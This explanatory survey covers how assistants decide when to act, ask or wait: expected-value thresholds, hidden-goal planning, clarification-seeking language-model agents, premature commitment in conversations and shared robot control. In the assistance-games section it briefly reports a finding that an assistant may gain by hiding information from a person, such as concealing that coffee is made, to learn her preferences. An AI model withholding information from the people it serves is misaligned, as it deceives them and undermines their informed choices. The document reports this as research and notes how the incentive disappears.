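Let p be the probability that the guess is right, b the benefit of correct help and c the cost of wrong help, both compared with no help at all. The expected value of acting is

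p × b − (1 − p) × c

and the value of doing nothing is 0. Acting is therefore better when

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose fetching the plates saves her 10 units of effort if she is setting the table, but adds 15 if she is packing a lunchbox, because she has to clear them away first. The helper should then act if the probability that she is setting the table is above 15/25 = 0.6. Its estimate is 0.766, so acting saves her an expected 0.766 × 10 − 0.234 × 15 = 4.15 units. If clearing up would also make her miss a train, wrong help might be as bad as 90 units of extra effort. The threshold rises to 0.9, and the same helper should leave the plates where they are. If wrong help adds only 2 units, the threshold falls to 0.17, and the helper should act even on some guesses that are probably wrong.

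No single confidence level, such as 70%, suits all of these cases, and the rule works only if the probabilities are accurate.

The helper could also ask her what she is doing. Suppose she answers truthfully and the interruption reduces her benefit by q. If the helper can do as much for the lunchbox as for the table, it will save her 10 whatever she answers, so asking is worth 10 − q. With c at 15, this beats acting at once if q is below 5.85. If the helper can only fetch plates, hearing that she is working on the lunchbox prevents a mistake but saves her nothing. Asking is then worth 7.66 − q, and the limit on q falls to 3.51.

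When the penalty for wrong help is 90, acting at once is worse than doing nothing, so asking only has to be better than doing nothing. It is better whenever the penalty for asking is below 10, or below 7.66 if the helper can only fetch plates. But asking has no value if the helper would do the same thing whatever the answer.

### Three options and two thresholds

This way of thinking about assistants goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check.

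Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't act, and the user wants the help or doesn't. In the formula above, b is the difference acting makes when the user wants the help, and c is the difference it makes when she doesn't. If the program can also ask, there are two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting. LookOut offered only one service, so asking gained nothing when the user said no. For a program like that, if b is 10 and asking reduces the value of the outcome by 3, the thresholds are as follows.

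| Cost of wrong help | Wait if p is | Ask if p is | Act if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 90 | below 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.97 | above 0.97 |

The range in which asking is best widens as the stakes rise and narrows as the penalty for asking grows. If the penalty is 15 for wrong help and 6 for asking, the two thresholds meet at 0.6 and asking is never the best option.

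Horvitz points out that these values depend on the situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower on a large screen, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of what she is reading, and when she is in a hurry, because she loses more if help doesn't come.

LookOut had other ways to make its mistakes less disruptive. If it couldn't tell which day an email meant, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. It also delayed its offers of help, because data from several users showed that they wanted more time with longer messages before accepting. If the user ignored a question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

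Horvitz describes this design but doesn't measure how much effort it saved. The values were defaults, and few users could say how many units of effort to assign to an unwanted calendar. LookOut let users set the two thresholds directly instead, which is probably easier.

### When waiting brings more evidence

An assistant that waits can usually still act later, but the simple threshold only compares acting now with never acting. Suppose the woman with the fork is about to open either the plate cupboard or the lunchbox. Her next step will reveal her goal, and helping her then will still save her 8. If the helper can assist with either goal, waiting is worth 8, almost twice the 4.15 it can expect from acting at once. It should therefore wait, even though its confidence is well above 0.6.

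Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, treat help as a series of such decisions. Their *hidden-goal Markov decision process* specifies the possible states of the world, what the person and the assistant can do, the likely result of each action, and its reward or penalty given the person's goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can choose to do nothing on its turn. The assistant sees everything except the goal, which stays fixed until the task ends, and tries to maximise the total reward from the person's point of view.

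Finding the best strategy can be extremely hard even when every action has a predictable result. Fern and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. However, their proof uses unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. In most real tasks, her first few actions rule out many goals, so the researchers use a shortcut.

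After each of her actions, their program updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule. It starts with a Boltzmann model of the person and adjusts it as it learns her habits. It then scores each action a that it could take in state s:

score(s, a) = Σ P(g|O) × Q(s, a, g)

The sum is over all goals g, and P(g|O) is the posterior probability of each. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a and then helping as well as possible, assuming the assistant knows the goal is g. The program takes the action with the highest score. Researchers call this method *QMDP*, from Q and "Markov decision process". Some robot arms that share control with a user choose their movements this way.

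QMDP is a form of *hedged assistance*, which chooses the action with the best expected result over all the goals that are still plausible. The alternative, *predict-then-act*, picks the most likely goal and helps with that. Suppose a robot has time for only one job. It could fetch the plates, which is worth 4.15 as before, or clear the worktop, which would save the person 6 whether she is setting the table or packing a lunchbox. A predict-then-act robot with a threshold of 70% would fetch the plates, while a hedging robot would clear the worktop, because it would prefer the plates only if it were more than 84% sure she was setting the table.

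### Tests with doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested their method on 12 computer science graduate students in two simple games. In one, the player crossed a grid to fetch something such as wood or gold, and had to open a door before each move. The assistant tried to open the right door first. With two versions of the method, players needed 51% and 55% fewer actions than the minimum required without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

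These savings are large, but the game made the assistant's job easier. The player lost nothing if a wrong door opened, and the researchers told her which goal to pursue, so she had no reason to change her mind.

The researchers also prove that an even simpler rule works well in some settings. At each turn, the assistant offers the help that suits the largest share of the goals it hasn't ruled out, weighted by their prior probabilities. Each time the person turns down an offer, the total prior probability of the remaining goals falls by at least half, so with 16 equally likely goals she rejects at most four offers. The proof assumes that she is competent and always accepts useful help. It also assumes that useless offers are harmless, which is seldom true of a message that pops up while she is reading.

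Rejected offers were also useful evidence in a test with 810 real requests to open or save files. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions if the simulated user ignored them. The simulated user needed 1.23 clicks on average to reach the right folder, compared with 1.37 for an existing program that guessed only once and considered fewer folders.

### Why QMDP never asks

QMDP calculates the value of each action as if the assistant will know the goal from its next turn onward. This makes waiting look better than it is and questions look pointless.

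Suppose a helper can assist with either the table or the lunchbox. Helping with the right one is worth 10 points to the person, and each turn of delay takes away 1. QMDP scores waiting at 9 because it assumes that the helper will know her goal next turn. Asking a question also takes a turn and subtracts a further q points, so QMDP scores it at 9 − q. Waiting therefore scores higher than asking, however small q is. If the helper has learned nothing by its next turn, the scores are the same and it waits again. If she has paused to see what the helper will do, neither may act for some time.

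Fern and colleagues' other way of scoring actions assumes the opposite, that the assistant will act once and then leave the person to finish alone. Waiting then has no benefit, so the assistant acts sooner. The researchers compared the two methods in their second game, in which players followed one of eight recipes. The method that acts sooner reduced players' actions by 64%, compared with 54% for the one that tended to wait until one recipe was clearly the most likely. This fits the threshold formula, because most mistakes in this kitchen did little harm. The researchers had barred the assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl, which nobody could undo. But the method that acts sooner would also never ask a question, since it assumes the assistant will leave before it can use the answer.

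An assistant can recognise the value of a question if it looks several turns ahead and considers how each answer would change its later actions. Fern and colleagues expected a little of this search to be enough, but their assistants could not ask questions. In simulations of the door game, looking ahead raised the savings from 54% to as much as 62%, but each decision took about 80 times as long. In the kitchen, it made no significant difference. QMDP's flaw seems to do little harm when a person's actions soon reveal her goal anyway.

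### Keeping more than one goal within reach

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combines QMDP with inference from both words and actions. Its program, CLIPS, assumes that a person has a joint plan for herself and the assistant, and that what she says describes part of it. A language model estimates how likely her words would be under each possible plan. If she asks for "the red key" when there are three, CLIPS can use where she is heading to infer which one she means.

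CLIPS updates its beliefs only on what the person says and does, even though a joint plan also includes the assistant's actions. If it treated those actions as evidence too, an assistant that had done nothing so far could mistakenly conclude that the person must have a goal that doesn't require its help.

In tests on 30 problems in a maze with four gems, locked doors and single-use keys, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a version that used only words and 0.31 for one that used only actions. Of the keys and doors it chose, 97% were right. Plans with the other methods took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps. CLIPS also chose better than the average of 100 people who judged the same kind of problem, although the person it helped was simulated.

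In one problem, the player asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. Her most likely goal is the blue gem. One door offers the quickest route to it but would leave the green gem out of reach. CLIPS opens the other door, which leads to both gems. The researchers compared CLIPS with a method that picks a goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the best plan for it. That method opened the door that would leave the green gem out of reach 66% of the time.

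Hedging protects only the goals that the assistant considers plausible, so it can't make up for a wrong model of the person. In the one maze problem where CLIPS inferred the goal badly, the player had taken a poor route to the gem she wanted. CLIPS confidently did the wrong thing, while the random method sometimes happened to help. This isn't a good argument for choosing at random, since the random method did worse on average.

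Watching for longer can help. In the main test, CLIPS fixed its probabilities before it started to help. When the programs could keep updating their probabilities, the version that used only actions raised its share of correct choices from 43% to 88%. CLIPS had less to gain because it had already learned most of what it needed from the player's words. In one household problem, though, updating left the assistant and the simulated person stuck reacting to each other.

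### When the person is a player too

Fern and colleagues model a person who ignores what the assistant believes. In an *assistance game*, by contrast, the person and the assistant share one objective that only the person knows, and she can choose her actions partly to show the assistant what it is.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that this complicates the inference because what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Suppose she is building one of two shapes from blocks. A block on top suits both shapes, while a block at the side suits only the first. If she is trying to be understood, a block on top is much stronger evidence for the second shape, since she could have signaled the first by placing a block at the side.

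In an assistance game, the shared objective can lead an assistant to ask questions without anyone programming it to, but it can also lead to stranger ways of getting information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that if a person chooses whatever has the best immediate result, the assistant may do best by hiding information from her to learn what she prefers. For example, a robot might hide that the coffee is already made so that her choice of drink depends only on her taste. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences, which is a good reason to let it ask.

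Assistance games are even harder to solve exactly than hidden-goal problems, so researchers long studied them only in simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) applied them to the block-building video game Minecraft, where an assistant had to help a person build a structure without knowing the design. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, far too many to score one by one as QMDP does. The program extends AlphaZero, which plays games by searching through possible future moves. A neural network predicts what the person will do and how much reward each action will bring, so the search can account for uncertainty about the design.

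AssistanceZero outperformed assistants that learned by imitation or by trial and error without such a search. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is strong evidence that an assistant can plan under uncertainty without a short list of goals. But AssistanceZero still relies on predictions of what people will do, and removing a Minecraft block is much easier than unsending an email.

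### Finding out what to ask

Language-model agents can ask almost anything, so they have to recognise when a question would help and what to ask about. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because many shirts look suitable or because it doesn't know the size. It can resolve the first uncertainty by searching more carefully, but only the user can tell it the size. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent report two numbers at each step, one for its confidence in its next action and one for how much the request leaves open. The agent asks a question when the second number passes a threshold.

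Matsnev tested this on five language models with household and shopping tasks, half of which had details deliberately left out. On the household tasks, the method scored 73% higher than one that used a single confidence number. Agents score higher when they ask if details are missing and don't ask if the request is complete. The score doesn't include the burden a question places on the user.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that the reason for the uncertainty should also determine the question. If a home assistant has data only on what most people like, it could ask whether the user usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it has data on her habits but not on what she is doing now, it could ask whether she is working on her screen. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, it should wait for another reading. If she has no fixed preference, it should stop asking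 and choose something easy to reverse. The proposal is sensible, but An and colleagues have not tested it.

Another approach is to train a model to ask informative questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use this reward:

reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

The averages are over the words, or parts of words, in a description of the user's true goal. If an answer doubles the probability the model assigns to each one, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. The simulated user reveals details only in response to specific questions, so the model can't earn a reward by asking a vague one.

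On retail and airline tasks, agents succeeded 15.4% of the time without asking questions. When they could call a small, untrained model to ask questions, they succeeded 14.9% of the time and called it 4.2 times per task. Training that model with a reward for information gain raised success to 17.8%, with 1.3 calls per task. Training it instead to ask questions that another language model rated highly lowered success to 13.2%, so a highly rated question isn't necessarily useful. The improvement from information gain is modest, and the reward ignores the burden of a question and whether its answer would change what the agent does.

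### What a question costs the user

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, try to measure how much of the user's attention questions take up. Each optional question counts as one unit, plus up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking. A language model rates readability out of 20 and value out of 10, so a question rated 16 for readability and 4 for value counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 units.

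To check this measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher calculated burden more tiring 75% of the time. This agreement came mostly from the value of the questions and very little from their length. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, though, which may feel different from being interrupted.

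The main test covered eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users, who revealed details only when asked. With no limit on questions, the models averaged 49.4 out of 100 for their work. The table shows the effect of limiting them to one, two or three questions per task.

| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
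|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The losses look small partly because agents that never ask already earn many of the points. Limiting agents to one question loses about half of the points that questions add. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much the user values their attention. Questions beyond a limit of three added about 1.8 points per unit of attention, so a user who would give up two points to avoid one unit is better off with that limit.

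In theory, an agent should need no fixed limit, because it can weigh the value of each question against the burden of asking it. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this in which the agent asked only if it estimated that a question would provide enough information. This didn't reduce the demand on users' attention, and the agents scored two points lower than when they could ask freely. In tests on three models, agents that combined this rule with a fixed limit chose less valuable questions than agents with the limit alone. These results suggest that language models are poor at estimating the quantities used in the comparison, though they don't refute the theory.

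Some models ask far better questions than others. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When agents checked each question against a record of what the user had already said, the demand on users' attention fell by a further 13%, and agents lost few points. Checking without that record did more harm than good.

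Asking fewer questions isn't always better. On the shopping tasks, even agents with no question limit uncovered only 31% of the requirements the simulated shopper withheld. The right number of questions also depends on how much users volunteer. When simulated users disclosed only what GPT-6 Astra asked about, checking its questions under a limit of one raised its score by 11.7 points. With the benchmarks' original users, who were instructed differently, the same check lowered its score by 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues don't know which kind of simulated user is more like a real one.

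## Committing too early and failing to let go

An assistant makes a *premature commitment* when it acts as if a goal were settled before it has enough evidence. The threshold rule for acting should prevent this, but only if the assistant's probabilities are accurate. Researchers have measured the harm from such mistakes in simulated homes, where the assistant fetches things, and in conversations, where it writes answers.

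### When to hand over the plate

In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a helper for a simulated flat where someone does chores such as setting a table or filling a dishwasher. The helper sees the whole flat and everything the person does, but not her goal. There are 661 possible goals, which differ in the objects she needs, how many of each, and where they go.

To avoid planning for every goal after every action, the helper uses a neural network that compares the flat's current state with its initial state and proposes 20 goals. For each of these hypotheses, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. If she does something that isn't in a predicted plan, the helper drops that hypothesis. The network proposes 20 new goals when no hypotheses are left or the 15 steps have run out. This is a rough form of inverse planning, since each hypothesis is either kept or dropped. The same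 goal can appear several times among the 20, and the helper uses its share of the remaining hypotheses as its probability.

The helper then looks for a useful piece of work, or *subgoal*, such as getting a plate onto the kitchen table. It scores each one like this:

score = p × steps saved − helper's steps − w × added disorder

Here p is the share of hypotheses in which the subgoal is part of the final goal or a step towards it. The steps saved are the person's steps to reach the subgoal minus the helper's, or zero if the helper would be slower. The last term, which has a fixed weight w, measures how much further the subgoal would take the flat from its original state.

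Suppose every hypothesis involves a plate, but in half of them it goes on the kitchen table and in the other half on the coffee table. The helper needs 10 steps to take a plate to either table or to the person. She would need 30 steps to pick one up herself and 40 to get it onto a table. If we leave out disorder, which is about the same in each case, taking the plate to the kitchen table scores 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 and handing it to her scores 1 × 20 − 10 = 10, so the helper hands it to her. It would take the plate to the kitchen table instead if the plate went there in more than two thirds of the hypotheses.

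The disorder term also lets the helper undo its mistakes. If the helper is holding a third fork when the person needs only two, putting the fork back saves her no steps, but it can still be the best thing left to do.

Puig and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks in two flats that the network had not seen in training, with a planner simulating the person. NOPA saved more time than any other helper that had to infer the goal. A helper that ignored the person's actions and did whatever suited the most goals saved little time, so hedging is little use without inference. A predict-then-act helper always pursued the most likely goal. NOPA's advantage over it was larger when the network had trained on 300 examples instead of 6,000 and guessed less accurately. But the predict-then-act helper also lacked NOPA's check against the person's actions and its way of scoring subgoals, so the comparison doesn't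 isolate the benefit of keeping several hypotheses.

A helper that was told the true goal reached a speedup of 1.29, where 1 means finishing in half the time. A version of NOPA that never put things back was only slightly slower than the full version, but it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the flat, so measuring speed alone would have missed most of that harm.

Ten people then played the person's part in 40 trials, working alone, with NOPA, with the helper that pursued the most likely goal, or with one that pursued a random goal. The helpers ranked in the same order as before. NOPA's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the planner, but with ten tasks the study could easily have missed a real difference.

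### One guess or several

*MindZero* provides a cleaner comparison. Its household experiments use the same kind of tasks and NOPA's method of choosing how to help, but a language model guesses the goal, listing ten possibilities at a time.

Nobody tells the model the true goals during training. It earns a reward for hypotheses that explain the person's actions:

reward = Σ q × log(likelihood × prior) − Σ q × log q

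The sums run over the listed goals, and q is the probability the model gives each one. The second part, including its minus sign, is the *entropy*, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly. For the fork from the drawer, the likelihoods were 0.881 for the table and 0.269 for the lunchbox, and each goal had a prior of 0.5. If the model puts all its probability on the table, its reward is −0.82. If it gives the table 77% and the lunchbox 23%, which is the split Bayes' rule gives, its reward is −0.55, the highest possible for these two goals. Without the entropy term, the model would get the highest reward by putting all its probability on the table.

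The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, using a small model called Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Household speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| No check that a goal is plausible | 17.0% |
| One hypothesis instead of several | 10.3% |
| No entropy term | 5.2% |
| No training | 2.3% |

A job of 100 steps takes about 84 with a 19.1% speedup and about 91 with a 10.3% speedup, so limiting the model to one guess removed almost half the benefit. The plausibility check mattered less. It discourages goals that include every object in the flat, because such goals would explain almost anything the person did.

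The version without the entropy term could still list several hypotheses, yet surprisingly it did even worse than the version limited to one. According to the paper, the model became overconfident in one guess too early, but that doesn't explain why it did worse than a model that could make only one guess. These results come from a single small model and have no margins of error, so the gap between the full method and the last three versions is more trustworthy than the order of those three.

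Twelve people from Johns Hopkins University also did four household tasks each. They finished 2.6% faster than people working alone when the untrained Qwen model guessed their goals, and 19.7% faster when the trained one did. With Google's much larger Gemini-3-Flash, they finished 23.4% faster, which was not significantly different from the result with the trained model. The standard error for the trained model was 6.3 percentage points, so the true average speedup could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 32%. This is still good evidence that the method helps real people, at least when a researcher has set the task and the goal doesn't change.

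### Guesses that never settle

An assistant can also fail by never committing long enough to finish anything. *MindZero*'s other test uses a 10 by 10 grid with eight objects, where a simulated person wants to put two of them side by side. The helper can save time by fetching one of the two. Small models trained with the method gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash both gave 0.0%. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up before the task ended.

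Suppose a helper is in a corridor with a red block five squares to its left and a blue block five squares to its right. If its best guess alternates with every step, it goes left, then right, and never reaches either. If it walked three steps toward the wrong block before turning round for good, it would reach the correct one after eleven steps. The helper on the grid already hedged between two hypotheses at a time, but this offers little protection if both can change at every step.

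GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash date from December 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since released better models. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning, because the helper had to respond in real time. The test had only 20 tasks, and it favoured the trained models, which had practised on 1,000 tasks in the same kind of grid and had been told that the person always goes to the nearer object first. The large models' guesses were also mostly wrong until near the end, so a helper that changed its guess less often might have gone to the wrong block.

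In the household test, the same two models gave speedups of 9.4% and 17.7%, so they don't always fail this way. The helper's design may also matter. NOPA keeps a hypothesis until the person contradicts it or 15 steps have passed, which should make its guesses steadier than those of a model that starts over at every step.

### Early answers in conversation

A chat assistant faces a similar choice when a request arrives in pieces. It can answer at once or find out more first. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions across several messages. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The answer is five hours. In the split version, a simulated user asks how long the boy needs and then gives the other facts one message at a time. An assistant that answers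 before the user mentions the melting will say three hours.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when the original came in one. When the same pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording needed to split the instruction explains little of the drop.

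Performance fell mostly because the models became less reliable. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times and compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs were only 16% worse in the split conversations, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A user who got a poor answer could therefore often have got a good one by trying again.

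On the coding and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models almost always answered immediately. The difference in scores doesn't prove that answering early was the cause, because models may answer early on different problems from the ones where they wait. But the models' later answers also suggest that early ones do harm. On most of the tasks where the researchers measured length, answers grew with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. The models seem to have added to their old answers instead of starting again.

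Warning the models that the request would probably arrive in pieces raised scores by only about 1%. Repeating all the earlier requirements in every message helped more but didn't restore the original performance.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7% to 48.5% on four of the six tasks. They think early answers are a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. They also object that the simulated users don't correct wrong assumptions, whereas a real person might.

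Liu and colleagues also argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the conversation doesn't contain the missing information. This is unconvincing for a benchmark in which the user has stated every requirement by the last message. Their own results also weaken the argument, since GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6% when another language model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, using general rules learned from a few examples.

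Training also seems to work. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the whole request, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that rewarding a model both for correct answers and for holding back when it lacked information raised its score from 62.6% to 75.1%.

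### Corrections that leave the old answer in place

The users in Laban and colleagues' study mostly added details. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a later message contradicts the assistant's first interpretation. In its example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers and has to say why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone it chose for the board.

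The researchers, who work at Meta, generated 290 tasks in writing, planning and coding and gave them to two Google models from 2025. Each task had an ambiguous request and a clarification, and the order of the two varied.

| Model | Complete request | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

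The information was equivalent in all three cases, but success was lowest when the ambiguity came first. Lin and colleagues caution that this result alone doesn't prove the models held on to an early interpretation, because models can be sensitive to message order for other reasons, such as a bias toward recent messages. But a simple bias of that kind is an unlikely explanation, since it should have helped when the clarification came last.

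When the ambiguous request came first, coding tasks succeeded only 24.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for writing. Coding tasks may simply be harder, but the researchers also measured *contamination*, a score for traces of the rejected interpretation in the final answer, which is more direct evidence. It was about twice as high for coding as for writing (0.256 against 0.125). This makes sense because a wrong assumption about what a program receives can shape every function in it, whereas a wrong tone is easier to edit out. The models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but changed their approach in only 86.4%.

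Telling a model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and reduced contamination from 0.100 to zero. This *rollback* experiment and the other supplementary tests had only 200 trials in total, so the ten-point gain may amount to a few tasks. In another of these tests, models that answered immediately committed to a wrong interpretation 40% of the time. They never did so when they asked first, but some contamination remained unless they also rebuilt the answer from the clarified request.

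Keeping several hypotheses worked well in the simulated flat but did badly here. When the researchers prompted the models to list several interpretations, contamination rose from 0.177 to 1.029. This is probably because nothing made the models remove an interpretation once the user had ruled it out, so it stayed in their context. By contrast, NOPA deletes a goal when the person's actions contradict it, and *MindZero*'s training rewards the model for lowering that goal's probability.

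Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models, both from the same family, and that Gemini-2.5-Pro judged the answers, including its own. They also describe the rollback experiment as a check on their explanation, not a general remedy. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that efficient recovery depends on finding the earlier message where the misunderstanding began. Language models often fix an error when someone shows them where it is, but they struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback.

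### From answers to actions

These conversation experiments mostly graded text, and Lin and colleagues leave agents that use tools to future work. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that take actions such as changing bookings or placing delivery orders. The researchers compared 139 pairs of conversations. In each pair, GPT-5.4 succeeded with an ordinary simulated user but failed at the same task with a more difficult one. Premature commitment was one of three recurring weaknesses. For instance, when users revealed their requests bit by bit, the agent often failed to go through all the options. The researchers treat these patterns as associations, not proven causes of the failures.

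A physical helper's earlier actions can also mislead it, much as a chat model's old answer does when the model builds on it. NOPA's network proposes goals by comparing the flat's current state with its starting state, and the difference includes anything the helper has moved. If the helper has wrongly put two plates on the coffee table, the network may take them as a sign that the person is setting that table. The check against the person's actions should eventually correct this, but a chat model that rereads its own answer has no such check.

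The harm measured in conversations doesn't carry over so directly to robots. Laban and colleagues gave each conversation the score of its best answer, so a wrong early answer did harm only if it spoiled the later ones. A robot that takes plates to the wrong table has already wasted the trip, and someone has to bring them back. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to put all the requirements into one message and start a new chat, but starting over is harder in a kitchen.

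Frequent changes of mind, however, matter much less in text. A chat model could reinterpret a request after every message and lose little, if its last answer was right and did not depend on the earlier ones. The helper on the grid lost all its benefit by doing the same thing. Starting afresh after every new piece of evidence is therefore a poor strategy for a robot. It should drop a goal that the person's actions clearly contradict, but a small shift in probability is seldom enough reason to turn round halfway to the cupboard.

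## Sharing control of a robot with its user

When a person steers a robot arm with the robot's help, both move the arm at once, so if the robot guesses her goal wrong, it hinders her while she is still trying to do the task. If a robot takes plates to the wrong table, by contrast, someone can fix the mistake later. People with motor impairments may share control of an arm to pick up a cup or eat a meal, which is slow without help.

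*Arbitration* is the rule that sets how much of the final movement comes from the user and how much from the robot. The usual rule is *blending*, a weighted average of two commands:

final command = (1 − a) × user's command + a × robot's command

Each command is a direction and a speed. The robot's share of control, *a*, ranges from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the robot does. Suppose the user is aiming for a mug, but her hand shakes and adds a sideways drift of 4 cm per second. If the robot steers straight for the mug and *a* is 0.5, the drift falls to 2 cm per second.

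*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) describes several earlier designs as versions of this formula. In some, *a* is always 1 for one part of the movement, such as the angle of a cylinder that the user is pushing into a socket. In others, *a* jumps to 1 when the arm gets close to its target. Many robots raise *a* gradually as they become more confident about the goal.

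### Pushing against a wrong guess

Suppose the user wants the mug on her right, but the robot has inferred that she wants the glass on her left. She pushes right at 10 cm a second and the robot steers left at the same speed. If the robot's share of control, a, is 0.2, the arm moves right at 6 cm a second, so she reaches the mug slowly. If a is 0.5, the arm stands still. If a is 0.7, the arm moves left at 4 cm a second, although she is pushing right as hard as she can.

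*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) analyses how a user can become trapped near the wrong goal. The robot steers toward each possible goal in proportion to that goal's probability, and pulls harder toward goals that are further away. The analysis sets a to 0.5. The user can escape only if her pushing changes the robot's belief about her goal.

Suppose the glass and the mug are 30 cm apart, and the user's strongest push equals the robot's pull from 9 cm away. If the robot is certain that she wants the glass, the two commands cancel out when the arm is 9 cm from it, and she can get no closer to the mug. If the robot gives the mug a probability of p, the arm can get as far as

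9 + 30 × p cm from the glass

so she can't reach the mug until p is at least 0.7. Jeon and colleagues' remedy is to train the controller so that, even when the robot is confident, some movement of the joystick still takes the arm toward each of the other goals.

The robot can mistake its own movements for evidence of what the user wants. If it infers the goal from where the arm started and where it is now, moving the arm toward the glass raises its estimate of the probability that the user wants the glass, so it takes more control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) avoids this loop by updating the probabilities using only the user's control inputs.

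### When the average is worse than either command

Blending can go wrong even when both commands are safe. Suppose a vase stands in front of the arm, which has to pass at least 10 cm to one side of the vase's centre. The user's command would take the arm past it 20 cm to the left, and the robot's would take it past 20 cm to the right. The blended command takes it past at

40 × a − 20 cm to the right

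If a is 0.5, the arm goes straight into the vase. It hits the vase whenever a is between 0.25 and 0.75. A robot that raises a smoothly from 0 to 1 has to pass through that range.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, proves that blending is not, in general, the best way to combine agreement with the user, safety and efficiency. Blending follows from his more general model only under restrictive assumptions, including that the user and the robot each have only one likely path. A vase in the way violates this assumption because there is a good path on each side of it and a bad one between them. Trautman instead models the user's and the robot's paths together as one probability distribution, which can give weight to the paths on both sides of the vase and very little to the one between them.

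The proof doesn't show how often blending causes trouble in practice. A separate collision check could stop the arm before it reached the vase, but the arm would still have taken neither of the two good ways round. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports that researchers have since used Trautman's approach for wheelchairs, but that designers often still begin with the plain average.

### Timid and aggressive help

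How quickly *a* should rise depends on how often the robot is wrong and how much harm its errors do. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) reports an experiment on this with eight students. Each student steered a robot called HERB by moving their own arm, which a sensor tracked. The task was always to grasp the farther of two objects on a table.

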